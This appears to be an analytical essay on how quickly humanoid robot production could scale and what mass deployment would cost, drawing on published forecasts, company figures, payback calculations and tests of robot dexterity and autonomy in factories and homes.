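Other assumptions make the estimate faster, namely that money is unlimited and that demand jumps because robots have suddenly become good at most manual tasks. If robots improved gradually, or if buyers waited to see whether early models lasted, companies would have less reason to build 20 enormous factories at once.

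### A billion robots a year from car plants

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) estimates that converted car factories could be making about a billion robots a year within five years. The estimate assumes that factories could convert half of their car-making capacity, measured by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. At about 80 kilograms per humanoid, half of that would be about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

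Estimating by floor space gives a total about ten times lower. By Denain and Rivière's figures, a robot factory makes slightly fewer robots per square foot than a car factory makes cars, so converting every car plant in the world would produce only about 80 million humanoids a year. The estimates differ because Todd expects about nine robots in place of each car, while the floor-space comparison implies roughly one.

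A robot is much lighter than a car, but workers or machines must assemble and test its many small joints, so weight is probably the less reliable guide. Todd's ratio will look more reasonable if Tesla makes a million robots a year at Fremont in the space where it used to make two car models.

Converting every car plant would also stop car production. Converting only half of them would still yield half as many robots, and robot production would have to double only once more to make up the difference.

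A reader who commented on Todd's essay raised a more serious objection. Factories depend on several layers of suppliers, often spread across a whole region, and a shortage of one part can shut them down. The commenter also considered cars simple compared with humanoids, because car parts tolerate larger errors. Humanoids would be closer to surgical robots or chip-making equipment, which people still build largely by hand, and each humanoid would need careful calibration. The commenter expected humanoids to take 20 years to go from the laboratory to mass production.

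AgiBot's 20,000 robots show that companies can already make more humanoids than this comparison suggests, although simple models need less precision than the machines the commenter had in mind. The point about suppliers has held up better. Lambert reports that Tesla's suppliers have struggled to maintain quality as volumes rise, and that its assembly workers have had to deal with misaligned parts. Making a billion humanoids a year would also require 2,000 times as many planetary and cycloidal reducers as the world makes now. Denain and Rivière's most optimistic estimate is a 30-fold increase by 2030.

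Todd says the expansion could take much longer if factories can't switch to making robots. If production doubled every year, it would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots to a billion. At 30% a year, a rate Todd says many large companies have sustained, it would take about 44 years. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion two to ten times faster than any in the past.

Denain and Rivière's highest figure for 2030 is 15 million robots a year. Reaching a billion a year would require 67-fold growth, or about six doublings. They estimate that production of mature products doubles every 10 to 16 months after a demand shock. At that rate, production would reach a billion a year five to eight years later, between about 2036 and 2039. Starting from five million a year, it would take six to ten years.

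The faster of these paths takes eight to eleven years from the shock at the end of 2027, compared with Todd's five. The two estimates, a billion robots and 15 million, are closer than they look, because a few more years of growth at these rates greatly increases the total. The longer path also assumes no help from robots or advanced AI throughout the 2030s, which becomes hard to believe once there are tens of millions of capable robots.

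### Magnets and chips

Most small, powerful electric motors contain magnets made with neodymium and other rare-earth metals, so humanoids need these magnets too. There should be enough for the first few million robots a year. On Denain and Rivière's figures, factories already make enough servo motors, including the magnets in them, for about 4.5 million humanoids a year. Building a billion humanoids a year would take about 220 times as many motors, and mines and magnet plants would have to expand enormously.

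Export restrictions are the more immediate danger. China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets and began to require export licences for some of them in April 2025. Further restrictions could delay Tesla and Figure, but would affect world production of humanoids less, since almost all of it is Chinese.

In the interview with Moorhouse, Binder argues that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier to growth, partly because engineers can often substitute other materials. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, for example, Binder notes that motors wound with aluminium instead of copper are about 1.3 times larger and heavier, which is acceptable for most industrial uses. Motors can also work without rare-earth magnets, though they are larger or less efficient. Extra weight would matter little for a pump bolted to the floor, but a humanoid has to carry its motors, and heavier arms need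 stronger shoulders.

Chips are a harder problem for Binder's projection that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. An advanced chip factory takes two to four years to build, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Each silicon wafer takes months to pass through thousands of steps, and engineers often have to make real chips to find out why some fail. Robots would add little inside the factory, because machines already do almost everything except maintenance and repair.

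Chip-making capacity grows slowly. SEMI, the industry's trade association, has projected that capacity for the most advanced chips will grow 14% a year, which would double it in a little over five years. The computing power available to AI has grown much faster because each generation of chips does more and AI takes a growing share of production.

In Binder's calculations, growth would still be very fast even if computing cost ten times as much. This is a good answer to concerns about the price of chips, but a weaker one to concerns that companies couldn't make enough of them in time. High prices would encourage companies to build chip factories, but those factories would take years to produce their first chips.

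Whether the delay limits robots depends on how much computing each one needs. Binder's figure for matching a human brain is roughly the capacity of one Nvidia H100. If every robot needed that much to itself, 10 million robots would use a tenth of the 100 million H100-equivalents that Cunningham supposes for 2030, and a billion robots would need ten times that stock. If the stock doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in a little over three years, but data centres would also need chips from it.

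Robot makers could use less computing power per robot. A machine that only moves boxes doesn't need to run a model that can also prepare tax returns, and a robot could carry a modest chip and rely on a data centre when something unexpected happened. A shortage of chips would then limit the number of robots able to do difficult or unfamiliar jobs, while factories kept producing simpler ones.

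## What a mass deployment would cost

Manufacturers will build robots by the million only if customers expect to earn their money back. Customers have to buy the robot, install it and adapt the workplace to it. After that they pay for repairs, electricity and the computing power to run its software.

### What robots cost today

Humanoids sell for about $1,500 to $200,000. China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) gives yuan prices for the Bumi, T1 and Kuavo in the table below, and Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) gives one for the R1. Crowe's *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (2026) gives the price of Digit, Agility's humanoid for warehouses and factories.

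| Robot | Approximate price | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | $1,500 | Consumers |
| Unitree R1 | $4,300 | Consumers and developers |
| Astribot T1 | $13,000 | Industry |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | Researchers, schools and entertainers |
| Leju Kuavo | $45,000 | Data-collection centres |
| Agility Digit, next version | $200,000 | Warehouses and factories |

The cheapest models cannot replace a worker. The G1, for example, is the size of a child. Robots meant for heavier work still cost a lot to build. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*, Bank of America estimated that the parts of a Chinese humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025, while Western companies spent $90,000 to $100,000 producing each of their early robots. In *Agility Robotics*, Sankar (2026), an investor who went through Agility's stock-market filing, writes that Digit's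 parts will cost about $150,000 at launch.

Industrial arms typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, but an arm can't do much on its own. *Le prix du robot n'est qu'une part du coût complet d'une installation* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) describes a thyssenkrupp plant in eastern France where two arms tighten screws on engines that hang from an overhead conveyor. The engines sometimes swing, so the plant also needed a 3D camera to track them and an outside firm to put the system together. By a common industry rule of thumb, a finished installation costs two to three times as much as the arm. Good public data are scarce, and thyssenkrupp has not published its budget.

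Humanoids might be cheaper to install because they can use workplaces designed for people. Agility plans to charge only $20,000 to deploy a $200,000 Digit. Customers might also have to pay to rearrange shelves, train staff or connect the robot to their warehouse software.

### Whether prices will keep falling

Todd expects mass production to make humanoids much cheaper. The cost of solar panels fell by about 20% each time production doubled, and estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. Todd starts with a robot that costs $100,000 when the world makes 10,000 a year. If production grew 1,000-fold, which is about ten doublings, a 20% fall with each doubling would cut the cost to roughly $10,000.

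The result depends heavily on the rate. If the cost fell 5% per doubling, the same robot would still cost $60,000, and at 40% it would cost $600. Todd adds that a humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car, so its cost might eventually fall to $1,000 to $2,000. But weight is a doubtful guide to cost, just as it is to factory capacity.

Unitree's accounts show why falling prices can be a misleading guide to production costs. Its average humanoid sold for 593,000 yuan in 2023 and 167,000 yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, a drop of 72%. Over the same period, its average production cost fell only 15%, from 73,200 to 62,200 yuan. Most of the price drop therefore came from a smaller profit on each robot, which Unitree can't repeat indefinitely. Humanoid production worldwide doubled at least three times in those years, so under Todd's rule costs should have fallen by about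 half. The comparison is rough because Unitree also changed the mix of models it sold.

Forecasts for the next few years fall on both sides of Todd's 20%. Agility aims to cut the cost of parts for a Digit to $75,000 when it makes 1,000 a year and $30,000 when it makes 10,000, a fall of 24% for each doubling of production. Bank of America expects Chinese parts costs to fall below $17,000 per humanoid by 2030, with 1.2 million humanoids shipped that year. Manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025, so this forecast implies a fall of only about 11% per doubling.

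### The cost of a useful hour

A buyer who is choosing between a robot and a worker needs to know what an hour of the robot's work costs:

cost per useful hour = yearly cost ÷ hours of useful work a year

A robot's yearly cost is the price of buying and installing it, divided by the number of years it lasts, plus a year's upkeep, electricity and computing. An hour of its work counts in full only if it gets as much done as a person would in that time, so a robot that runs for 2,000 hours at half human speed does 1,000 hours of useful work.

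Published estimates of what a robot costs range from $2 to more than $35 an hour, largely because they measure different things. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026), a commentary written with the investor Navin Chaddha, traces the lowest figure to the consultancy Roland Berger. That figure covers energy, software, network access and routine maintenance, but not the robot itself. It is also a prediction of what running costs could be "in the future" (Roland Berger, *Labor for 2 dollars per hour*, 2026). JPMorgan estimates $10 to $12, and figures above $35 come from early industrial deployments.

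The hourly cost of a robot such as Digit depends heavily on how many hours it works. A customer who buys one would pay about $400,000 over five years, including $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. That is $80,000 a year, or $40 an hour if the robot works a single shift of 2,000 hours a year and $20 if it works two. Agility assumes that a warehouse worker costs about $30 an hour, so Digit is cheaper only if it works more than about 2,700 hours a year.

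Even this assumes Digit keeps up with a person. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker, which would double the cost of replacing an hour of human work. Digit would then have to run for more than 5,300 hours a year, or almost 15 hours every day, to compete with a $30-an-hour worker. A busy warehouse might have enough work to keep a robot running that long, but most small businesses would not.

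Electricity would be a small expense, since Todd calculates that a robot drawing 300 watts uses about three cents' worth an hour. The cost of computing is harder to predict. Todd thought it might be as much as $10 an hour at first, based on the price of running OpenAI's o1 model on a constant stream of text and video. If AI programs became three times as efficient every year, as Todd expects, it would fall to about a cent an hour within six years.

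### How soon a robot would pay for itself

Payback time is how long a machine takes to earn back what it cost to buy and install. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

The table changes Binder's assumptions one at a time, with each row keeping the changes above it. These are illustrations, not forecasts.

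| Assumption | Cost at the start | Saving per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works around the clock at human speed | $30,000 | $263,000 | 6 weeks |
| Works 2,000 hours a year | $30,000 | $60,000 | 6 months |
| Works at half human speed | $30,000 | $30,000 | 1 year |
| Needs $5,000 of upkeep a year | $30,000 | $25,000 | 1.2 years |
| Costs twice its own price to install | $90,000 | $25,000 | 3.6 years |

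The wage is the best-supported number, at least for the United States. Agility uses $30.50 an hour, and Sankar puts the full cost of an American warehouse worker at $24 to $28. In countries with lower wages, the robot would take much longer to pay for itself.

If JPMorgan is right, today's humanoids work at about half human speed, though some do better after a lot of tuning. Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026) reports that robots from the Chinese company Robotera handled about 100 parcels an hour at first in a logistics centre and took half a year to reach 1,200, the pace of a skilled worker. Nobody has published the cost of the engineers' time during those six months.

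Upkeep of $5,000 is probably too low for now. Agility expects to spend about $15,000 a year on software and maintenance for each Digit, and charges customers more than twice that. With $15,000 of upkeep, the robot in the last row would take six years to pay for itself, longer than the five years Agility expects Digit to last. The assumed installation cost, twice the robot's price, is typical of industrial arms but may be too high for humanoids.

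The number of hours a robot will work is the least certain. Agility says a customer could recover the price of a Digit in 1.1 years, but this assumes that the robot works 120 hours a week and leaves out deployment and maintenance. Including them raises the payback time to 1.4 years. At 2,000 hours a year, it would be almost nine years. The Digits at customers' sites have worked about 65,000 hours in total, roughly what Agility expects from two robots over their lifetimes. Figure's robots worked about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant, less than one person works in a year. Huxiu found no project for which a company had published the price, the working hours, how often people had to step in and the money saved.

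No robot on sale today would therefore pay for itself in six weeks. If AGI could control robots as well as people control their bodies, it would solve the speed problem and might make installation much simpler. Binder's example would then be more realistic, though robots would still need repairs and some factories would still close at night.

### The bill for 100 million robots

A fleet of 100 million robots would cost $3 trillion at $30,000 each. It would cost $9 trillion at $90,000 each, which could mean either a more expensive robot or a cheap one that is hard to install. The fleet would be about 2,600 times the number of humanoids that manufacturers shipped in the first nine months of 2026.

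Americans privately invest roughly $5.5 trillion a year in houses, business premises, equipment, software and research. The cheaper fleet would cost a little more than half of one year's investment, and the more expensive one more than a year and a half's. Spread over five years, they would cost $600 billion or $1.8 trillion a year. The largest American technology companies plan to spend roughly $700 billion in 2026, mostly on AI data centres. The cheaper fleet would need about that much each year, and the more expensive one about two and a half times as much. Buyers in other countries would also pay for some of the robots.

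The price would probably fall a great deal as the fleet grew. Suppose that humanoids cost $100,000 each once manufacturers have built 50,000, and that the cost falls by 20% every time the number built doubles. The next 100 million would then cost an average of $13,000 each, or $1.3 trillion in total. If the cost fell by only 10% per doubling, they would average $37,000 each, or $3.7 trillion in total. An average of $90,000 is therefore unlikely unless installation stays expensive or robots that can do a worker's job need much costlier parts.

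Spending would continue after the fleet was complete. If robots lasted five years, owners would have to replace 20 million a year, which would cost $600 billion at $30,000 each.

### Who would pay

Start-up investors could not finance a fleet on this scale. Bank of America estimates that these investors put $4.3 billion into humanoid companies in 2025, about 0.14% of $3 trillion. Most of the money would have to come from banks, bond markets, leasing firms and the profits of large companies.

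Agility's plans show how leasing might work. A customer can lease a Digit for $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee. A lease would bring in $535,000 over five years, compared with $400,000 from a sale, but Agility would have to pay for the robot long before it had earned the money back. Its largest order, worth more than $300 million if the robots meet certain conditions, is a three-year lease of 1,000 Digits. Sankar calculates that Agility would have to spend about $150 million on parts to fill it.

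Sankar supposes that a lender covers 80% of the cost of each robot's parts at 12% interest. To repay the loan within the three-year contract, Agility would owe about $4,000 a month, almost half of the customer's fee. Spreading the loan over five years would lower the payment to about $2,700, but if the customer didn't renew, Agility would owe two more years of payments on a robot that might be idle. Humanoids have no established resale market, so a lender couldn't count on getting its money back by selling the robot.

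Customers that run only one shift would be the most likely to leave. At $8,500 a month, Digit costs about $49 an hour on a single shift, and Sankar estimates that it has to work 300 to 350 hours a month to match the cost of a warehouse worker. Minevich favours charging for completed work instead of for the robot. Customers would not pay for idle machines, but the supplier would bear the loss and might find it harder to borrow.

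### What high interest rates would do

If robots could do most physical work, many companies would want to borrow at the same time, and interest rates would probably rise. Binder expects investment to surge and investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which could make consumer goods more expensive for a while.

High rates would matter most for robots that take years to pay for themselves. At 12% interest, the savings from the robot with a payback time of 3.6 years would take five years to repay its loan, which might be the robot's entire working life. Above 28%, the yearly interest on the $90,000 loan would exceed the $25,000 saved each year, so the savings would never repay it. For the $30,000 robot that saves the same amount, the savings would cover the interest at rates of up to 83%. In Binder's original example, six weeks of interest at 12% would be only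 about $200.

Interest rates could rise a long way if an automated economy grew by 60% or more a year, because lenders could earn similar returns elsewhere. Companies would then put robots first into factories that could use them day and night, and leave less profitable jobs until later. Expensive credit would slow the arrival of robots in homes and small firms, but it would not stop the most productive uses.

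Falling wages could have a similar effect. All these payback times assume that a robot replaces labour worth $30 an hour. If the first 50 million robots pushed down pay for physical work, the next 50 million would save their owners less.

### Whether buyers would wait

When prices fall quickly, a customer can save money by waiting. In June 2026, Unitree cut the starting price of the R1 by a quarter, from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan, a difference of about $1,450. Waiting makes sense if the expected price drop is larger than the savings the robot would bring in the meantime.

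A company usually wouldn't benefit from waiting for a capable robot to get cheaper. If a $30,000 robot saves $25,000 a year and its price is about to fall by 20%, a company that waits a year gains $6,000 and loses $25,000. Digit is an exception for customers that run a single shift. It would save them about $25,000 a year after maintenance, while Agility hopes to cut the cost of each robot's parts by $75,000 once it makes 1,000 a year. These customers would do better to wait, provided that Agility passed on most of the reduction within three years.

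Owners also risk having their robots become outdated when better models arrive. Agility reduced the book value of its assets by $2.8 million in 2025. It didn't say which assets, but Sankar suspects they were older Digits retired before the end of their planned five-year life. If a new Digit lasted only three years, an hour of its work on a single shift would cost about $55 instead of $40. New software could extend the life of some robots, but it couldn't upgrade hardware such as their hands.

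If too many customers waited, production would grow slowly and costs would fall slowly. Leasing reduces the problem for customers, who can return an outdated robot when the contract ends, but the leasing company then has to find another use for it.

### Whether money or factories would run out first

Money is currently the tighter limit, because few buyers can be sure that a humanoid will save them money. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* by Li (2026) is subtitled "Mass production outruns proven demand", and Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026 support this. According to 杨, warehousing and logistics, the work Digit is designed for, accounted for only 5% of humanoid shipments, while guiding visitors and helping shoppers accounted for 19%.

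The situation would reverse if robots could do most manual jobs. Denain and Rivière consider production of up to ten million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 ambitious but plausible. At $30,000 each, ten million would cost $300 billion, less than half of what technology companies are spending in 2026. At $90,000 each, they would cost $900 billion, about a sixth of American private investment, but could earn that back within a few years. Investors could probably raise that money sooner than manufacturers could make the reducers and other scarce parts. Until new factories opened, extra money would mostly push up the price of robots.

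## Whether today's robots lack minds or bodies

Most of today's humanoids can't yet do much useful work. In the Asterisk interview, Cotra asks whether this is because they have "bad bodies" or "bad brains". If the problem is control, AGI would make existing designs useful at once, and companies would only have to produce and install more of them. AGI could also control many of the five million industrial robots already working in 2025 (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). If the problem is hands, joints or a sense of touch, engineers would first have to invent better ones. AGI could help with the designs, but someone would still have to build prototypes and test how long they last.

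### The case for missing minds

Binder thinks control is the main problem, partly because little industrial work needs hands. Binder used a US government database of job tasks to look at the occupations an economy needs to build more factories, power plants and robots, and weighted each task by the number of people who do it.

| What the task requires | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| No body, because a remote worker could do it or an automated plant would not need it | More than half |
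| Operating a machine such as a truck or crane | 6% |
| Looking at, measuring or reading something | 8% |
| Movement and manual dexterity | 33% |

An AI could operate trucks and cranes through added sensors, and fixed cameras or drones could do most of the looking. About half of the remaining manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can arrange everything to suit the machines. Outdoor jobs make up 32% of the remaining work, and maintenance and repair make up the rest. By this count, only about a sixth of all the work needs a robot with something like hands in a place not designed for robots. But Binder did not check the construction tasks individually, so the conclusion that machines could do them is a judgement about the whole group.

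Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, gives some idea of what a robot's body could do with a better mind. Researchers have recorded people using simple grippers this way to do a wide range of household and tabletop jobs. An operator in a virtual-reality headset has used NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry, though slowly and clumsily. The recordings include little heavy work and few tools. Binder thinks this matters less in a factory, where engineers can bolt a drill to a robot's arm.

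People also manage well with poor hands. Some amputees farm, weld and work on building sites with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers worked by a cable and gives almost no sense of touch. People with permanently numb fingers learn to guide them by sight. Binder concludes that a good enough mind can make up for crude hardware, and an AI would have a further advantage because one robot's practice could benefit all the others.

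Cotra also leans towards thinking that today's robots lack minds, since she thinks better software mattered more to self-driving than better cars did. If AI could control today's humanoids well, it would immediately have thousands of bodies. She is less sure about hands, and would like to know whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million. If so, good hands are missing only because they aren't yet profitable to make.

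### The case for missing bodies

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), argues that humanoids can't match human hands without a much better sense of touch. Brooks began building humanoids at MIT in 1992, and his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has long experience with the question and a commercial interest in it.

A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long.

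Binder draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence, because people with numb fingertips do eventually succeed. Losing touch makes a task like this slower, but slowness matters less for a robot that can work all night. However, the woman with numbed fingertips could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, which is more than most robot grippers can measure.

Brooks also thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. AI learned to recognise speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit sound and pictures. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch. A video of someone tightening a bolt shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. His objection is partly about minds, since an AGI that learned by trial and error, as people do, might not need millions of recordings. But it would still need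 sensors to learn from its mistakes.

Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Most factory robots still use two flat jaws or a suction cup. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

Binder agrees that robot hands are far worse than human ones but considers this mostly irrelevant to industry. A welding robot doesn't need fingers to hold a torch, and engineers can redesign parts so that simple grippers can handle them. This is a good reply for new factories, but it doesn't defend the claim Brooks disputes, that a company could put a humanoid in any existing job without changing the workplace.

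Touch sensors have also improved. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a hand by the company Sharpa with more than 1,000 sensors in each fingertip, about as many as a person has, although even Sharpa doesn't claim to have solved general-purpose dexterity. Brooks criticised Figure for planning to train its robots on video alone, but Figure's latest humanoid has touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* explains that the robot's control software uses both. Companies have yet to show that robots can use touch sensors as well as people use their fingertips.

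#### Bodies that last

Lee shares Brooks's doubts about hands, but he is at least as worried about durability. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Human tissue also heals, and engineers have no equivalent.

Better control would help less with durability. An AI could avoid falls and notice a strange noise early, but it couldn't stop a gear from wearing out. Binder considers durability an ordinary engineering problem, because industrial arms already lift as much as 2,300 kilograms and some are sealed for use in foundries. Those arms are heavy, stand in one place and draw power from the wall. A humanoid has to carry its own motors and battery, so engineers can't simply copy their design.

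Lee accepts that reliability can make up for poor hands. He thinks cheap, durable robots could do most tasks, though people might first have to redesign machines with bigger knobs. That is close to Binder's view. Lee says rapid growth in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have grown rapidly in 2026, but few of the robots went to factories and warehouses, so the growth is only weak evidence that today's robot bodies are good enough to do profitable work.

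### Why remote-controlled robots are rare

Sceptics argue that today's robot bodies are inadequate for most jobs. If the bodies were good enough, companies could already hire people to control them, since a human operator supplies the general intelligence that AGI would add. Many people around the world would operate a robot for a few dollars an hour, yet very few have such a job.

This argument is serious because a robot with a human operator could cost less than a warehouse worker. A $20,000 robot, the price of a NEO, would cost $2 an hour before repairs if it lasted five years and worked 2,000 hours a year. An operator paid $5 an hour would bring that to $7. If the robot worked at a quarter of human speed, it would cost $28 to do what a person does in an hour, slightly less than the $30 an hour that Agility assumes for a warehouse worker. If such robots were available and reliable, some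 warehouses should have hired operators for them by now.

Part of the explanation may be that cheap humanoids are very new. NEO's first US deliveries were due only in 2026. Another part is that operators get limited feedback and control. Benjie Holson notes in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025) that they usually can't feel the forces on the robot's wrists and can do little more with its fingers than open and close them. An AI could read the robot's sensors directly and move every joint at once. A robot's body can therefore do at least as much as it does under teleoperation, and the shortage of operators is only moderate evidence that today's bodies are inadequate.

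Salvador reports that 1X's upcoming NEO robot will come with basic autonomy, and that owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise harder chores. How much help these experts have to give, and which jobs they still can't do through the robot, would be better evidence of whether robots lack minds or bodies than any demonstration so far.

### What robots could do on their own in 2026

*Where Autonomy Works*, by Rivière and Denain (2026) of Epoch AI, is the most careful independent assessment. It covers 14 tasks and counts only robots that acted without human control. Rivière and Denain relied on research papers, company videos and interviews rather than testing the robots themselves, so much of their evidence is not independent.

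| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Regular commercial use | Picking and placing varied items, underwater inspection |
| Pilot projects | Delivering food, transporting a person inside a large building |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
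| Only parts of the task shown | Assembling flat-pack furniture, cooking simple meals |

Robots typically took three to ten times as long as people. Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work for 20 hours a day, or fold laundry while its owner is out. The bigger problem is that most robots have succeeded only with the objects and rooms they trained on. This suggests that robots lack minds rather than bodies, since a robot physically able to fold one shirt is physically able to fold another.

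Robots' work is much easier in a controlled setting such as a warehouse. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, stows books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time. Vulcan has no legs and works in an area closed to people, so it doesn't have to keep its balance or avoid injuring anyone.

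Some published successes also depend on hidden human help. Rivière and Denain doubt that NEO was acting on its own when 1X showed it watering plants. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but has acknowledged that people had to take control in many unusual situations.

#### Results from factories

Companies have published much higher success rates for narrow factory jobs. The five results below are the companies' own figures. Three appear in Maxam's *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift* (2026) and Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), and the other two in Rivière and Denain.

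| Company | Job | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Sorting car parts | 98% success in July 2026, up from 90.2% in March |
| Aitu | Separating pieces of one type of fabric | 97% success |
| PIABOT | Tasks at an electronics plant | 2,283 in eight hours without an error |
| CATL | Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% success at human speed |
| DYNA | Folding towels for commercial laundry customers | 99% of 200,000 towels acceptable over three months |

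A robot that attempted 2,283 tasks in a shift with a 98% success rate would fail about 46 times, or roughly once every ten minutes, and someone would have to deal with each failure. At 99.9%, it would fail two or three times. Better minds could help even if the success rate stayed the same, because an AI that noticed and corrected its own mistakes wouldn't need a person nearby.

A robot has also beaten a worker's time in at least one job. Xinhua reports that PIABOT's G2 cut holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for the worker who used to do it. But Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says that although humanoids can do individual steps well, they still can't run a whole production process without people.

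There is much less evidence about how long the machines last. In its 1,250 hours at BMW, Figure's robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts, or 72 an hour. BMW had to add safety barriers and improve the plant's wireless network. DYNA's robot once folded napkins for 24 hours without help, at about 60% of human speed. These runs show that the robots can work a full shift, but they are far too short to show that one would last five years.

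### A challenge that fell in three months

In September 2025, Holson, who works with Brooks, set roboticists 15 tasks that he thought would require new techniques. They included turning a sock inside out, spreading peanut butter and using a key. The robots had to act on their own, in an uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken. Brooks cited the tasks as examples of ordinary dexterity that robots lacked.

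Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. Within about three months, the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robots had no force sensors. A camera on each wrist recorded how the rubber fingers and the object bent, which the software used to estimate how hard the robot was pressing. Holson had thought the key and peanut butter tasks would require a sense of force, and he now admits he greatly underestimated what cameras and simple grippers could do.

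This is strong evidence against the claim that robots need human-like touch for everyday jobs, but the robots were unreliable. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%. Rivière and Denain add that the company didn't show its robot using a key in locks other than the ones in its demonstrations. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make such a robot fail.

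The project also tested the contribution of a robot foundation model, an AI model trained on many robots and tasks. Physical Intelligence adapted its model to each task, in most cases with less than nine hours of new data. When it trained a standard vision and language model with no earlier robot training on the same data, the robots completed none of the tasks. Better software therefore raised the success rate from zero to about half.

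Better software alone would not have let Physical Intelligence's robot do two of the hardest tasks. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool. Within months, in April 2026, the Chinese company Xingdong Era used a robot with a better body for the orange task, which it peeled with its hands, as GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports.

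Holson's second list, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, puts more emphasis on strength, speed and finger control. The tasks include hammering a nail, using an eggshell to separate the yolk from the white, and putting a cover on a duvet. Binder reports that nobody has yet completed this set. Holson describes current robots as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". He used to think useful home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six.

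### Robots in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure ran the largest published test of humanoids in strangers' homes. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots ran a new control model, Helix 2.5. They had practised all three chores elsewhere but had never seen these rooms or objects.

Figure tested its robots on household chores under rules that were strict for a company test. To pass the tidying test, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. It got no credit for a partly finished job, and it failed if a person had to step in for safety. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluators didn't know which model they were judging and that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%.

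Figure also tested a version without the general training on recordings of human behaviour. With the same body and the same practice at the three chores, it succeeded only 9% of the time. General training cut the failure rate from 91% to 44%, so poor control must have caused more than half of the original failures. This is the clearest measurement in favour of the view that today's robots lack minds rather than bodies. But the test can't identify the cause of the remaining failures, and Figure chose chores that its robot was physically able to do.

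The robots were also slow at delicate work. In Figure's video, tidying a room took about a minute and a half, but folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Figure's earlier video, *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, shows two humanoids tidying a whole bedroom in under two minutes. The newer test is more informative because Figure counted the failures as well as the successes.

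The robot fails at almost half of its chores, but the comparison suggests that better control would prevent a large share of those failures. AGI could provide that control without any change to the robot. The evidence for factories supports the same conclusion, at least for jobs that simple grippers can do. Durability seems the most likely cause of a hardware delay, because nobody has yet run large numbers of humanoids for years.

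### Work that would stay hard

Even Binder expects that the robots engineers could build today would fail at a few percent of industrial tasks. One such task is assembling wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable that connect the electrical parts of a machine. Machines can cut, strip, join and tape the wires, but none can lay out a whole harness, because the cables bend unpredictably and almost every design is different. Laboratory robots are only beginning to guide single wires into clamps.

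Robots have made more progress with plugging in cables. Rivière and Denain describe one that inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds for each. CATL's connectors are harder to insert because they hang from flexible cables. But these robots could all see and reach the socket easily, and no robot has yet wired the inside of a cramped computer case.

Brooks's argument is strongest for work in closed spaces. A person with numb fingers can compensate by watching them, but not when reaching for a bolt at the back of a cabinet or a connector behind a metal flange. Wrist cameras would help only if they fitted into the gap. Binder accepts that touch has to replace sight in such places, and that automation may take longest there.

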